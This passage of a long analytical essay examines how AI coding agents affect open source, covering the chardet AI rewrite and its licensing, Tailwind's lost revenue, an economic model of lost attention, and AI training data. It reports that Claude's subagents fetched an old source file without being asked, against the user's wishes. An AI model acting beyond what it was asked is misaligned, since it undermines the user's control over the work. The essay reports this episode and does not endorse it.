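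Blanchard has a good argument here too. The old chardet ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each keeping a running score. The new one passes the data through 12 stages in order, and each stage either gives an answer or narrows the possibilities. Blanchard also found many of the new version's techniques in encoding detectors that other teams had developed independently, which suggests that the techniques come from the problem and not from Pilgrim's code.

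Blanchard's account of the process has proved less reliable. He first said he had started "with no access to the old source tree", but the session transcripts he later published show that Claude read old files several times. He had asked for most of them and had written nearly all of their code himself. But in one session, Claude's subagents fetched a 567-line file without being asked, which Blanchard had wanted to avoid. The new detection engine was already finished, so that file can't have shaped it, but it may have influenced the compatibility code Claude was then writing.

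Richard Fontana, who helped write the current GPL and LGPL, sees no basis for requiring the new version of chardet to use the LGPL, since nobody has identified any protected material that survived in it. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open source lawyer Meeker considers this probably right. Pilgrim could still sue, but Corbet expects a lawsuit to be expensive and uncertain.

According to chardet's changelog, Blanchard replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD for all the new releases on 24 March. The MIT licence has one condition, which nobody could enforce if AI-written code has no copyright, and 0BSD has none. The change makes little practical difference to users. It also doesn't answer Pilgrim's objection, because if the new code did derive from the old, Blanchard couldn't release it under either licence without permission.

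Much of the anger was about the name. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that Blanchard's mistake was to publish the rewrite as the next version of chardet while calling it an independent work. Blanchard replies that under a new name, most users would have stayed on the slower, less accurate library. But because he kept the name, many of them received the new code, and whatever legal risk comes with it, through a routine update. A new name would have given them a choice, though it wouldn't have changed whether the code was derivative.

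### Clean rooms and trained models

Developers who want to replace a program without copying it can use a clean room:

1. One team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does.
2. A second team, which has never seen the original code, receives only the specification.
3. The second team writes a new program from it.

Compaq used the clean-room method in 1982 to copy the behaviour of the IBM BIOS, the software that starts up a PC. The method works because copyright protects code, not what the code does. To show copying, an owner generally has to prove that the other side had access to the original and that the two works are substantially similar. In a clean room, the people writing the new code have no access to the original, so any similarities must have a cause other than copying.

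A model trained on the original has already had access to it. Blanchard tested this by asking Claude to describe chardet from memory. Claude recalled the main design in detail, including how chardet classifies bytes and tracks which sequences are valid, but it got the class hierarchy wrong, left out several detectors, and invented names for states that have none in the code.

Meeker thinks AI can still help by acting as a neutral intermediary between the person who writes the specification and the new code. Blanchard used Claude for a similar reason, since he expected his own coding to repeat habits from a decade of working on chardet. But Blanchard knew the original code, and Claude had been trained on it. Starting in an empty repository and telling Claude not to copy may have made copying less likely, but neither step could undo that training. Blanchard's defence therefore depends on the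 finished code, as he acknowledges.

A stricter test would need a model whose training data did not include the original, which is hard to arrange for a popular library that has been public for twenty years.

The law doesn't require clean rooms, and people rewrote software from memory and documentation long before AI. Blanchard points out that the GNU project reimplemented Unix, and that many of its contributors had seen Unix code. AI agents have made such rewrites much less work. If five days with an agent is enough to replace a copyleft library, copyleft gives much less protection against a company that doesn't want to share its changes. Corbet adds that the same technique could threaten any kind of software licence.

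Someone still has to maintain the replacement. Meeker argues that maintaining it is almost always more expensive than complying with the original licence, and that users may not trust a rewrite from a stranger. chardet was unusual because its own maintainer rewrote it, so users could expect the same person to maintain the new code.

Large companies can overcome the trust problem more easily. Cloudflare used AI to reimplement Next.js in a week. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the result has about 67,000 lines of code and supports 94 per cent of the Next.js interface, though the remaining 6 per cent may contain the hardest cases. The rewrite gave Cloudflare a version designed for its own purposes, which would previously have taken years. Cloudflare didn't need it to escape copyleft, because Next.js has a permissive licence.

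### Licences that forbid training

If a maintainer added a ban on AI training to an open source licence, the software would no longer be open source as the term is normally used. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a licence may not restrict the use of a program in a particular field, such as AI training.

The Free Software Foundation's definition of free software, which lists four freedoms, has a similar effect. In *Is it free software?* (2026), the reader NYKevin argues that a blanket AI ban violates freedom 1, to study and change the program, and freedom 3, to distribute modified versions. For example, such a ban would stop somebody from training a small model on a single project and sharing the output under that project's licence. NYKevin accepts that nobody can usefully do this yet, and treats a narrower ban as a separate question.

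Copyleft also restricts people, as supporters of a training ban could point out, but it lets them use a program for anything as long as they share their changes on the same terms, whereas a training ban rules out one use. A clause requiring companies to open any model trained on the code would be closer to copyleft. It might still fail the definitions, and a company that relied on fair use could ignore it.

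That is also the main practical problem with a ban. It would stop a university researcher who reads licences carefully, but not a company that is confident of winning in court or a crawler whose operator nobody can identify. In the comments on Corbet's article, a developer called dskoll, who opposes AI and wants to prevent this kind of rewriting, admits not knowing a "legal and effective way" to do so.

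A ban would also come too late for existing code. Open source licences are designed to be perpetual and irrevocable, as GitHub notes in a post about a California AI law. A maintainer can change the terms of future versions if the other contributors agree, but anyone can keep using the last version released under the old ones. If courts decide that training does need permission, a ban would at least make clear that the maintainer hasn't given it. Companies would then also have to work out what the ordinary licences allow.

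### Closing the code

Projects can keep their code secret whatever courts decide. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its code on 14 April 2026 after five years of promoting open source. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* (Pumfleet, 2026), the company's co-founder gives security as the only reason, saying that AI has become very good at finding flaws in public code.

Cal.com's move to closed source changed less than its announcement suggested. Its commercial edition had been "source-available", meaning people could read the code but not use it freely, according to AlternativeTo's *Cal.com is going closed source with a major shift*. The company closed that edition and released the open source part as Cal.diy under the MIT licence, which is more permissive than the previous licence. It's FOSS adds that Cal.com had already rewritten core systems such as authentication,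 so the public code no longer fully matched what the company ran.

Cal.com's security reason for closing its code seems sincere, although a company may also do this to hold back competitors. FOSS Force had expected Cal.com to complain that people were using its code without paying, but found that it hadn't. Competitors can also now build on Cal.diy with almost no conditions, though it lacks the parts that Cal.com kept private.

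It is less certain that closing the code makes Cal.com safer. Attackers can no longer read new code, but they can still probe the running service and study the old code for flaws that remain in the new version. The website It's FOSS objects that the company treats AI only as a tool for attackers. When code is public, outsiders can also use AI to find and report flaws, as they have at curl. But somebody has to handle those reports, and a company may prefer to spend that time on its product.

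Other reported closures need checking. In February 2026, tldraw joked that it was moving its tests to a private repository so that AI agents couldn't use them to copy the software. Willison (2026) reported the move as real in *tldraw issue* and had to correct the report. A thorough set of tests describes what a program must do, so an agent can write a new version and correct it until every test passes. But a tldraw developer explained that moving the tests would slow the team down, and that the company's value lies in its decisions about the product.

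tldraw did change its licence in 2025, when version 4.0 introduced new terms for using the software in production. App Developer Magazine presents this as a way to balance the needs of the community with the company's finances, not as a response to AI.

Cal.com is a single company, so its decision can't show how often AI leads projects to close. AI could also discourage companies from publishing code at all. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies whose engineers write much of their software with AI aren't sure that copyright protects it, and are relying more on trade secrets. Trade secret law protects code only while the owner keeps it secret, so a company that relies on it can't release that code as open source.

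## Whether AI use removes what sustains maintainers

An open source project can lose the income that pays for its upkeep even as it becomes more popular, if most people use it through AI agents and never deal with its maintainers.

### What maintainers get back

Open source maintainers give their code away, but many get something in return from its users. Some sell a product alongside the free one, or host the free one for paying customers. Others earn money from consulting, find sponsors, or get jobs because employers have seen their work. Even maintainers who earn nothing may enjoy the recognition, and a good bug report saves them from having to find the bug themselves.

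Most of these returns begin when somebody pays attention to the project. A developer who needs a library might compare a few, read the documentation of one, and ask a question when something doesn't work. Along the way, the developer learns who wrote the library and what else they sell. A coding agent can choose a library, install it and write the code that uses it without the user ever learning the library's name. If the agent runs into a bug, it can fix the user's copy without telling anyone, as happened with SwiftTerm.

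Agents probably reduce some of these returns more than others. A project that finds customers through its documentation loses those sales when people stop visiting it. An employer or sponsor who looks at download counts can still see that a project matters, because agents download packages too. A company that pays its staff to maintain a library it needs has no reason to stop just because other people use the library through agents.

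### A model of lost attention

In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), the economists Koren, Békés and two colleagues built a mathematical model of what happens when these returns shrink. In the model, each user picks the package that suits them best, then decides whether to use it directly or through an agent. Developers learn how good a project is only after building it, and they release it only if the return from its users will justify the work of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. They also build new software partly out of existing packages, so a good supply of packages makes new software easier to write.

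AI has two opposite effects in this model. It makes every package easier to use and build on, which encourages developers to start more projects. But it also reduces the attention that maintainers get from each user. Let *a* be the share of use that goes through agents, and *d* the share of the usual return that a maintainer loses when a user switches to an agent. The return per user, compared with its level before agents, is then

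1 − *a* × *d*.

The paper's main result assumes that *d* is 1, which means people who use agents bring maintainers nothing. If agents handle 70 per cent of use, the return per user falls by 70 per cent, but the productivity gain makes software only about 12 per cent cheaper to develop. As a result, far fewer developers find developing it worthwhile.

The table shows how much the results depend on this assumption. It uses the paper's equations and preferred values with the same 70 per cent, and varies only how much an agent user brings in compared with a direct user.

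| An agent user brings in | Return per user | Projects started | Packages released | Average quality | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as a direct user | No change | +16% | No change | +5% | +57% |
| Half as much | −35% | −32% | −35% | +1% | +14% |
| Nothing | −70% | −74% | −70% | −5% | −36% |

Average quality starts to fall as agents spread if *d*, the share of the usual return that maintainers lose, is greater than *σ*/*θ*. *σ* measures how readily users switch from one package to another, and *θ* measures how readily they switch between direct use and an agent. When *θ* is high, people switch to agents that are only slightly better, so maintainers lose attention and users gain little. With the paper's values of *σ* = 1.5 and *θ* = 3, quality starts to fall if maintainers lose more than half the usual return.

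Koren and colleagues also calculate that agent users would have to bring in at least 84 per cent as much as direct users for as many developers to start projects as before. That is a demanding standard, because users can be better off with fewer packages if each one is easier to use. By the same equations, users are better off as long as agent users bring in more than about 35 per cent as much as direct users. The paper's title therefore fits its model only if agent users bring in very little.

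Some of the values are rough. The one for *σ* comes from a study of video games, because nobody has measured it for open source. The model also treats the cost of maintaining a released package as fixed, although maintainers care a great deal about how AI affects it. If AI cut that cost by 40 per cent, roughly the reduction in review time that respondents to the Linux Foundation's survey reported, the number of released packages in the bottom row would fall by 50 per cent instead of 70. If AI created more work than it saved, as it has for curl's security team, the number would fall by more than 70 per cent.

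*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), another paper on the economics of coding agents, treats Koren and colleagues' model as a theoretical prediction and recommends tracking whether people keep using and maintaining software, rather than counting new projects. Those counts could mislead even if the model is right, because it predicts that when only developers use AI, they start more projects but don't release more packages. Public code sites could then fill with software that nobody else uses.

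### Tailwind's missing visitors

The best-known example of lost attention is Tailwind CSS, a free tool for styling web pages. In a 2025 survey, 51 per cent of respondents used it, according to BetaKit's *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* (2026). Tailwind Labs, which develops it, made its money by selling website templates and other products, which people discovered through the documentation.

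On 6 January 2026, Tailwind Labs laid off three of its four engineers. That left three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee, according to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning*. Tailwind's founder, Adam Wathan, blamed AI in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 per cent, although Tailwind was more popular than ever.

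Wathan wrote this while turning down a pull request that would have published the documentation in a format designed for AI models, according to PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue* (2026). He now saw "no correlation" between making Tailwind easier to use and being able to pay for its development. The loss of income therefore led directly to less cooperation with AI developers, though models could still read the ordinary documentation.

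The drop in visits can't fully explain the drop in revenue. If both falls cover the same period, Tailwind kept 60 per cent of its visits but only 20 per cent of its revenue, so it earned a third as much per visit as before. The people who stopped visiting may have been the most likely to buy. Or visitors may no longer have needed the templates because an agent could write something similar. That would be a different problem from the one in the model, and bringing the visitors back wouldn't solve it.

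Dries Buytaert, who created the website software Drupal, favours this second kind of explanation. His *AI is a business model stress test* argues that AI makes it cheap to produce anything people can specify, but can't yet replace services that somebody has to keep running. On this view, AI threatens a company that sells templates much more than one that hosts software for its customers.

Sponsors responded to the layoffs within days. On 8 January, the team behind Google AI Studio, a tool for building apps from written instructions, said it had become a sponsor, and the online shop platform Gumroad took up a $5,000-a-month partnership, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs*. Tailwind CSS's *Google AI Studio* page also lists Google's product as a partner. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, Tailwind would need eight partners paying Gumroad's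 rate, or $60,000 a year each, to replace the three engineers it lost.

In September, the online shopping company Shopify agreed to acquire Tailwind Labs for an undisclosed sum. Wathan (2026) writes in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that the same team will keep maintaining the framework under the MIT licence, and that it has over 110 million installs a week. Install counts include automated builds, so they are a poor measure of how many people use it. Tailwind's paid products are closed to new customers, so the business that depended on visitors has stopped growing, but the free software has a new source of money. Shopify uses Tailwind heavily, so it has a reason to pay for maintenance however other people use it. However, a very popular project now depends on one company's plans.

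### Other projects' figures

Few open source projects publish their revenue, so much of the other evidence concerns attention. Koren and colleagues show that questions about Tailwind on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell while downloads rose. They also cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT reduced activity on the site by about 25 per cent within six months, compared with similar sites in places where people had little access to ChatGPT. *The Customer Is the Builder* points out that Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT, but the comparison with other sites helps to separate ChatGPT's effect from the earlier decline.

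AI hasn't reduced activity everywhere. Programming communities on Reddit, where members have stronger social ties, had no comparable drop, according to research by Burtch and colleagues cited in *Good Question!* (2026). People may still want to talk even when they no longer need a stranger to answer a technical question. Maintainers can also benefit when a chatbot correctly explains a setting that hundreds of people used to ask about, because they have fewer questions to answer. But they lose out if those questions would have led to sales or shown them which parts of the software confuse people.

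Some companies have gained customers through AI. Tailscale, which publishes much of its networking software as open source and sells a service based on it, had nearly 40,000 paying business customers in July 2026. BetaKit's *Tailscale catches AI tailwinds as it nears 40,000 paid business customers* (2026) connects its growth with a boom in recommendations from AI agents. Agents can bring customers to a company like this, as documentation did for Tailwind. Tailscale also sells a service that has to be kept running, which fits Buytaert's argument.

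The Linux Foundation's broader survey, *The State of Commercial Open Source 2026* (2026), is also encouraging. Of the 225 founders and leaders surveyed at companies that build their business on open source, 72 per cent consider AI a net benefit. Companies that changed how much of their main product was open in response to AI were about twice as likely to open more of it as to close it, so Cal.com's decision to close its code doesn't look typical. According to the Linux Foundation's announcement of the results, most companies also have more than one source of income, which gives them some protection if they lose one.

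The survey can't show that maintainers in general are better off. Founders whose companies had failed are unlikely to have answered, and a company can benefit from writing code faster even as its documentation loses readers. One of the sponsors was the cloud provider AWS, which sells AI services. The survey also leaves out the many volunteers who have nothing to sell. AI helps them mostly by making maintenance easier, as at SwiftTerm, and hurts them mostly by adding reports and patches they have to read.

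### What AI companies give back

Koren and colleagues would like AI companies to pay maintainers the way Spotify pays musicians. An agent's developer can already record which packages the agent loads, so it could divide part of its subscription income among their maintainers. In the model, this lowers *d*, because people who use agents would bring in money again. Payments would have to cover the packages that other packages depend on, or the maintainers of the least visible ones would get nothing. The scheme would also tempt people to publish packages just to get agents to load them, so somebody would have to check for fraud.

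AI companies' support has mostly taken other forms. In January 2026, Anthropic announced $1.5 million for the Python Software Foundation and open source security, which Willison called "outstanding news". On 17 March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two security programmes within the foundation, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, manage the money. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes the aim as helping maintainers stay ahead of threats that AI has made worse.

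GitHub also added $5.5 million to its own security fund, according to Particle.news' *Tech Giants Commit $12.5 Million to Linux Foundation Effort*. Part of this is credit for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which maintainers can use to run tests but not to pay reviewers. OpenAI gives some maintainers temporary free access to its models. Anthropic's free OSS Scanner can also add to maintainers' work, as it did at curl.

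These sums are small compared with the cost of the work. Contrast Security's estimate of the cost of reviewing AI findings comes to about $72 an hour. At that rate, handling security reports at the pace curl received them in spring 2026 would cost about $39,000 to $314,000 a year. The $12.5 million could pay for one year of this work at about 40 to 320 projects that receive as many reports as curl. If the Linux Foundation instead divided it among the 13,000 npm packages with over a million downloads a month, each would get about $960.

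Security grants don't cover ordinary pull requests either. The increase that Afroz and colleagues measured in 2025 came to about 27,000 extra pull requests a year across 294 projects. Reviewing them would cost about $1.9 million a year at one hour each and $72 an hour, though some of that money would probably go toward reviewing pull requests from the projects' own developers.

Other support for open source is much larger. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey's estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year, mainly through their employees' work. The $12.5 million is less than 0.2 per cent of that. This is reassuring for projects that large companies need and already help to maintain, because the companies' support doesn't depend on documentation visits. It does little for a popular library that no company's staff work on. Individual companies can also do more. Linuxiac's *Sentry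 Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers* (2026) reports that Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, has pledged the money to maintainers, foundations and the packages it depends on. Its pledge is 8 per cent of the $12.5 million that seven much better-known technology organisations gave together in March.

### Whether money buys reviewers

Money would have helped Tailwind, which had experienced engineers but could no longer pay them. Funding already gives Django's paid maintainers time for security reports. Some members of curl's security team have about three hours a week for the project. A grant that let one of them work on curl two days a week would raise that to about 16 hours, without the project having to train anyone new.

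A grant works only if the maintainer wants to change jobs or reduce their hours, and one year of funding is a poor reason to give up a permanent job. Some maintainers also took up open source because it wasn't their job, and pay won't make reading AI-written reports all day more interesting. A grant also doesn't replace the reward of teaching people, which Godot's maintainers miss.

Hiring new reviewers takes longer. Existing maintainers have to teach them the code and learn to trust their judgement, which uses the same scarce hours that the grant is supposed to free up. A project that no longer accepts newcomers will also have fewer people to hire. ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Foundation Announces New Funding to Bolster Open Source Security* quotes a similar warning about the March grants: "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". The Linux Foundation's programmes are meant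 to work directly with maintainers and fit new security tools into their projects' existing workflows. That could save reviewers' time if the tools help sort reports and fix flaws, but tools that mainly find more flaws would give the same few people more to read.

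## Whether AI developers lose training data

Maintainers who stop cooperating leave behind everything they have already published, and AI developers can keep training on it. But finished code is only part of what developers take from open source. They use four kinds of material:

- public code that already exists
- new code that people write
- the record of review and discussion around that code
- projects that run and have tests, which developers use for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts a task and a program scores the result.

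A ban on AI-written patches, a move to another forge and a decision to close the code affect these materials differently.

### Code that is already public

Software Heritage (2026), an archive of the world's public source code, held over 27 billion unique source files from 421 million projects in January and 28 billion files by late March. The archive preserves every version ever made public, so deleting a repository doesn't remove the archived copies.

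AI developers have already trained on this archive. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe using it to build a public training set of about 67.5 terabytes, or 32.1 after removing duplicates. They trained their model on issues, pull requests and documentation as well as code. They left out copyleft code and let developers opt out, yet the model did well for its size at the time. The model is now old, and commercial developers rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders can't tell how much losing any one source would hurt a leading company.

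### What a complete withdrawal would remove

The forges that object to AI are far smaller than GitHub. Codeberg had just over 300,000 repositories in late 2025. According to the software vendor Panto, GitHub had 395 million public repositories that year, more than 1,300 times as many.

The table estimates how much training data AI developers would lose if the objecting forges and every copy of their projects disappeared. SourceHut's size is a guess.

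| What disappears | Assumption | Share of the 421 million archived projects |
|---|---|---|
| Codeberg | Every repository is public and counts as one project | 0.07% |
| Codeberg and SourceHut | SourceHut has as many repositories as Codeberg | 0.14% |
| Codeberg and SourceHut | Each of their repositories is worth ten average ones for training | 1.4% |

The last row allows for the many public repositories that hold abandoned experiments or copies of other projects. Projects on GitHub could withdraw too. At most about 2 per cent of its 2,000 most popular repositories have a written ban on AI-written code, so at least about 98 per cent would remain even if all of those withdrew.

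Codeberg and SourceHut have not tried to withdraw the code they host. Zig moved from GitHub to Codeberg in November 2025, and its code is still public there. Zig's *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025) criticizes Microsoft's ownership of GitHub and the site's declining engineering. Codeberg's and SourceHut's rules exclude projects that AI mostly wrote, which may even make their code more attractive to companies looking for recent human-written training data.

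Blocking crawlers protects discussions better than it protects code. Cloning a repository copies the code and its history, but the issues and review comments are on the forge's web pages.

### GitHub's terms

Leaving GitHub changes what GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, may do with a project. Under the terms in force since 24 April, described in GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), users keep ownership of their content but license GitHub and its affiliates to use it to provide and improve AI models. GitHub says it does not train on the stored contents of private repositories.

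When people with Free, Pro or Pro+ accounts use GitHub's Copilot assistant, GitHub trains on their prompts, Copilot's suggestions and the surrounding code unless they opt out. It excludes Business and Enterprise customers. Code from a private repository can therefore reach the training data if its owner works on it with Copilot and hasn't opted out. GitHub may share this data with Microsoft, but not with outside AI companies for their own training. The opt-out covers only the use of Copilot, and GitHub's announcements don't include one for public repositories.

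The person using Copilot controls this setting, not the project's maintainer. The data GitHub says it may collect includes the code around the user's cursor, file names and the repository's structure. If a contributor opens a Codeberg project in an editor with Copilot, some of that project could become training data even if its maintainers object.

### How much new code AI writes

New public code is plentiful, but AI helps write more and more of it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19 per cent of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in mid-October 2025. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) examined 128,018 projects and put the figure at 22.2 to 28.7 per cent by 21 February 2026. They looked for instruction files for agents, commits that name an agent as author or co-author, and pull requests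 from agents.

In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, the same researchers (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found traces of coding agents in 71.8 to 76.2 per cent of projects created after late August 2025. Hora and colleagues cite this study and the earlier one for their figures of nearly 30 per cent of all projects and 76 per cent of new ones.

Those percentages are shares of projects, so a project with one AI-assisted commit counts the same as one that agents wrote entirely. The paper also gives ranges for the share of commits with AI traces, and the last two rows below combine those ranges with the number of projects in each range.

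| In April 2026 | Older projects | New projects |
|---|---|---|
| Projects studied | 127,670 | 12,794 |
| Projects with any trace of an agent | 26–33% | 72–76% |
| Projects with traces in over a fifth of recent commits | about 5% | about 27% |
| Average share of recent commits with traces | 1–6% | 6–30% |

The code in these new projects was probably still mostly free of visible AI involvement in April. The true share of AI-assisted code is higher than the visible share, because developers can turn off the traces that AI tools leave. AI-assisted commits are also larger than others, so they make up a larger share of the code than of the commits. But the new projects are unusual. Each had at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and ten stars within a few months of starting, and a large number were tools for AI agents.

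The April figures are also out of date. Agents wrote the first draft of over 40 per cent of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The number of these pull requests rose about sixfold to 110 million. GitHub's totals generally combine public and private repositories, so they don't measure how much of this work is available for training. But Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that contributions to public projects also more than doubled in a year, to 2.5 billion.

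People may not be writing less. These figures imply about 90 million pull requests without a detected agent in March and as many as 165 million in September. GitHub can't detect every agent, so undetected agents could account for all of the increase. Still, the figures show no sign of a collapse in human work large enough to leave AI developers short of training data.

The share of purely human code is falling because developers, including many maintainers, are adopting AI. Bans counter this decline, since Zig and SourceHut's projects will keep adding code that people wrote themselves, unless contributors lie about using AI. The supply does shrink when projects close their code or when people stop publishing because nobody notices their work, but neither loss shows up in totals this large.

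### Model collapse

Models trained on other models' output can gradually lose variety, a problem researchers call model collapse. Suppose one program in 1,000 solves a problem in an unusual way, and a model's training set contains 1,000 programs chosen at random. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them uses the unusual solution. If none does, a model trained on that set won't learn it, and neither will later models trained only on that model's output. Real training sets are much larger, but models also tend to overproduce common patterns, which makes rare ones rarer.

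In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the previous one. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10 per cent of the original data in each round, the models degraded only slightly.

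AI developers don't have to throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, let *E* be the error that one round of training introduces. If each generation learns only from the one before, the errors add up to *n* × *E* after *n* generations. If each generation's output joins all the earlier data, the newest batch makes up a smaller and smaller part of the total, and the error is only

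*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²).

This sum never exceeds 1.65 × *E*. After ten generations the error is 10 × *E* with replacement and about 1.55 × *E* with accumulation. The researchers found the same pattern in experiments with language models. Archives such as Software Heritage therefore protect AI developers against both collapse and deletion.

The calculation covers random errors, which partly cancel out. But if most models tend to handle passwords in the same insecure way, adding more of their code to the training data reinforces the mistake.

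Developers can also filter what models produce. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that even an imperfect checker can prevent the decline by selecting the better examples. Code suits this method because a computer can check it by running it. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 60 of them correct, and a set of tests passes 95 per cent of the correct programs and 10 per cent of the faulty ones. Then 57 correct programs and four faulty ones pass, so about 93 per cent of the filtered set is correct. Tests can't recover unusual solutions that models no longer produce, and they are a poor measure of how easy code is to maintain.

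Maintainers judge quality when they decide what to merge, which makes merged code especially valuable for training. Tired reviewers could therefore harm AI developers more than departing projects do. Review comments per line of code have fallen by more than half on AI-related projects since early 2024. If maintainers now merge changes they would once have questioned, a change's being merged is weaker evidence of its quality.

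### From a merged change to a training task

A merged change can also become a task with an automatic score. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built the original version of the benchmark this way:

1. They collected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests.
2. They restored the code to its state just before each change.
3. They ran the new tests on the old and the fixed code, and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change and passed after it.
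4. They gave a model the issue and the old code, hid the real patch and the tests, and used the tests to score the model's attempt.

A developer can apply this recipe to Grosse's username bug. The bug report becomes the task, and a test using a username that ends in a line break fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt such a task many times and adjusts the model towards the attempts that pass.

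About 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects yielded 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django. At the same rate, the 1.2 million pull requests that Afroz and colleagues studied in 294 projects would yield about 30,000. AI developers therefore have plenty of old changes to work with, though getting old software to run can take a lot of effort.

Old tasks become less useful for two reasons. A model may have seen the real patch in training and recall it, so developers need recent changes to test models fairly. Tasks also become too easy as models improve. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing from the comparison if every attempt succeeds. With eight attempts per task, a model that solves a task 90 per cent of the time will succeed on all eight in 43 per cent of cases. Today's best models solve most of SWE-bench Verified, so their developers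 need harder problems.

Projects that refuse outside patches can still supply new training tasks. A task needs an issue, a merged change and a test, and a project's own team can produce all three in public. Casual contributors make less than 2 per cent of the commits in popular projects, so losing them would remove few tasks. However, if the team's agents write both the patch and the test, the test may not cover cases the patch gets wrong, and a model trained on the task would then be rewarded for getting them wrong too.

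### The missing half of the conversation

Public review declines more than the supply of tasks. The discussion of the username fix shows why its author dropped one of the two changes Grosse had suggested. If one of Django's mergers had fixed the bug alone with an agent, the final patch might have been identical, but nobody outside would have seen which alternative they rejected or why.

Maintainers complain less about agents' syntax than about agents that fix the wrong thing, and a rejected patch with a good explanation could teach a model to avoid that mistake. But maintainers gave no reason for rejecting about a quarter of the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues found. A model can learn from these that somebody rejected the patch, but not why. Projects that close outsiders' pull requests automatically provide even less information, because the closure doesn't depend on the patch.

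AI-written work has also produced new records. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) draws on a public dataset of nearly a million agent pull requests from more than 100,000 popular repositories in 2025. Where people reviewed the pull requests, the dataset includes both the agents' mistakes and the corrections. Some projects have also made more of their discussions public. curl, for example, now discusses minor security flaws in public, including why some reported flaws turn out not to be flaws.

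Parts of the record are still growing, but nobody has measured whether the total amount of useful explanation is growing or shrinking. Falling comment rates suggest that each change now comes with less explanation.

### Questions that moved into private chats

The public record has shrunk on question-and-answer sites. Stack Overflow lost activity after ChatGPT appeared because people were using AI, not protesting against it. A developer who asks a chatbot how to fix an error leaves no public question, and nobody later points out that the answer no longer works.

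A good Stack Overflow thread gave models a question, several competing answers, votes, and corrections from people who knew better to train on. The old threads remain available, but they don't cover software released since. Newer models can partly make up for this by reading documentation and trying things out. Those methods are less likely to reveal problems that appear only on unusual hardware or after months of use, because someone has to run into those problems and write them down.

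AI companies still receive programmers' questions. GitHub collects Copilot chats from users who haven't opted out and records whether they accepted or changed Copilot's suggestions. A company can learn from an edited suggestion much as it once learned from a corrected public answer, but other companies and the public can't see the edit.

### Synthetic tasks and private data

AI developers can also make their own training tasks. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) introduced bugs into working projects, for example by having a model rewrite a function incorrectly. It kept the bugs that made existing tests fail and used a model to write many of the issue descriptions. This produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, or nearly 400 per project. SWE-bench's method produced about 190 per project and needed a real bug and a real fix for every task.

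With this method, a developer needs a modest number of projects that run and have good tests, and old copies are enough. No maintainer has to review anything. If half of those 128 projects closed, the developer could keep using its copies or create the same number of tasks by introducing twice as many bugs into each remaining project.

The tasks would be less varied, though. Someone who introduces a bug knows it is a bug and roughly where it is. A real report may stem from a misunderstanding, a fault in another package, or a feature that works as intended. Models trained mainly to repair broken functions get little practice at deciding nothing needs repairing. AI developers could write tasks in which the right answer is to change nothing, but they would need good examples of maintainers making that decision.

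Private data may replace some of any public data that AI developers lose. GitHub says that training on Microsoft employees' use of Copilot brought "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, and that it will add its own employees' data. It gives no figures, and it published the claim while asking customers to share their data too. Acceptance is also a short-term measure, since a developer may accept a suggestion and remove it a month later. The public history of an old project shows which changes lasted for years.

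Companies with large software teams can collect that longer history from their own repositories. Their agents also generate new records every day as engineers correct the agents' work. University researchers and small AI companies have much less of this data, and GitHub won't give them its users' data. They would lose the most if open source projects stopped explaining their decisions in public. Companies whose coding tools already have millions of users could replace more of the lost data.

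## Whether AI agents become less reliable

Libraries keep changing after a coding agent's model is trained, so the agent still depends on open source projects. It may need documentation for a new version, instructions for working in a project's code, a way to submit fixes, or someone who can judge whether a patch is good. Maintainers can withhold all of this help. Researchers have measured how much some of it benefits agents, but not whether the backlash has made any agent worse.

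### Functions newer than the model

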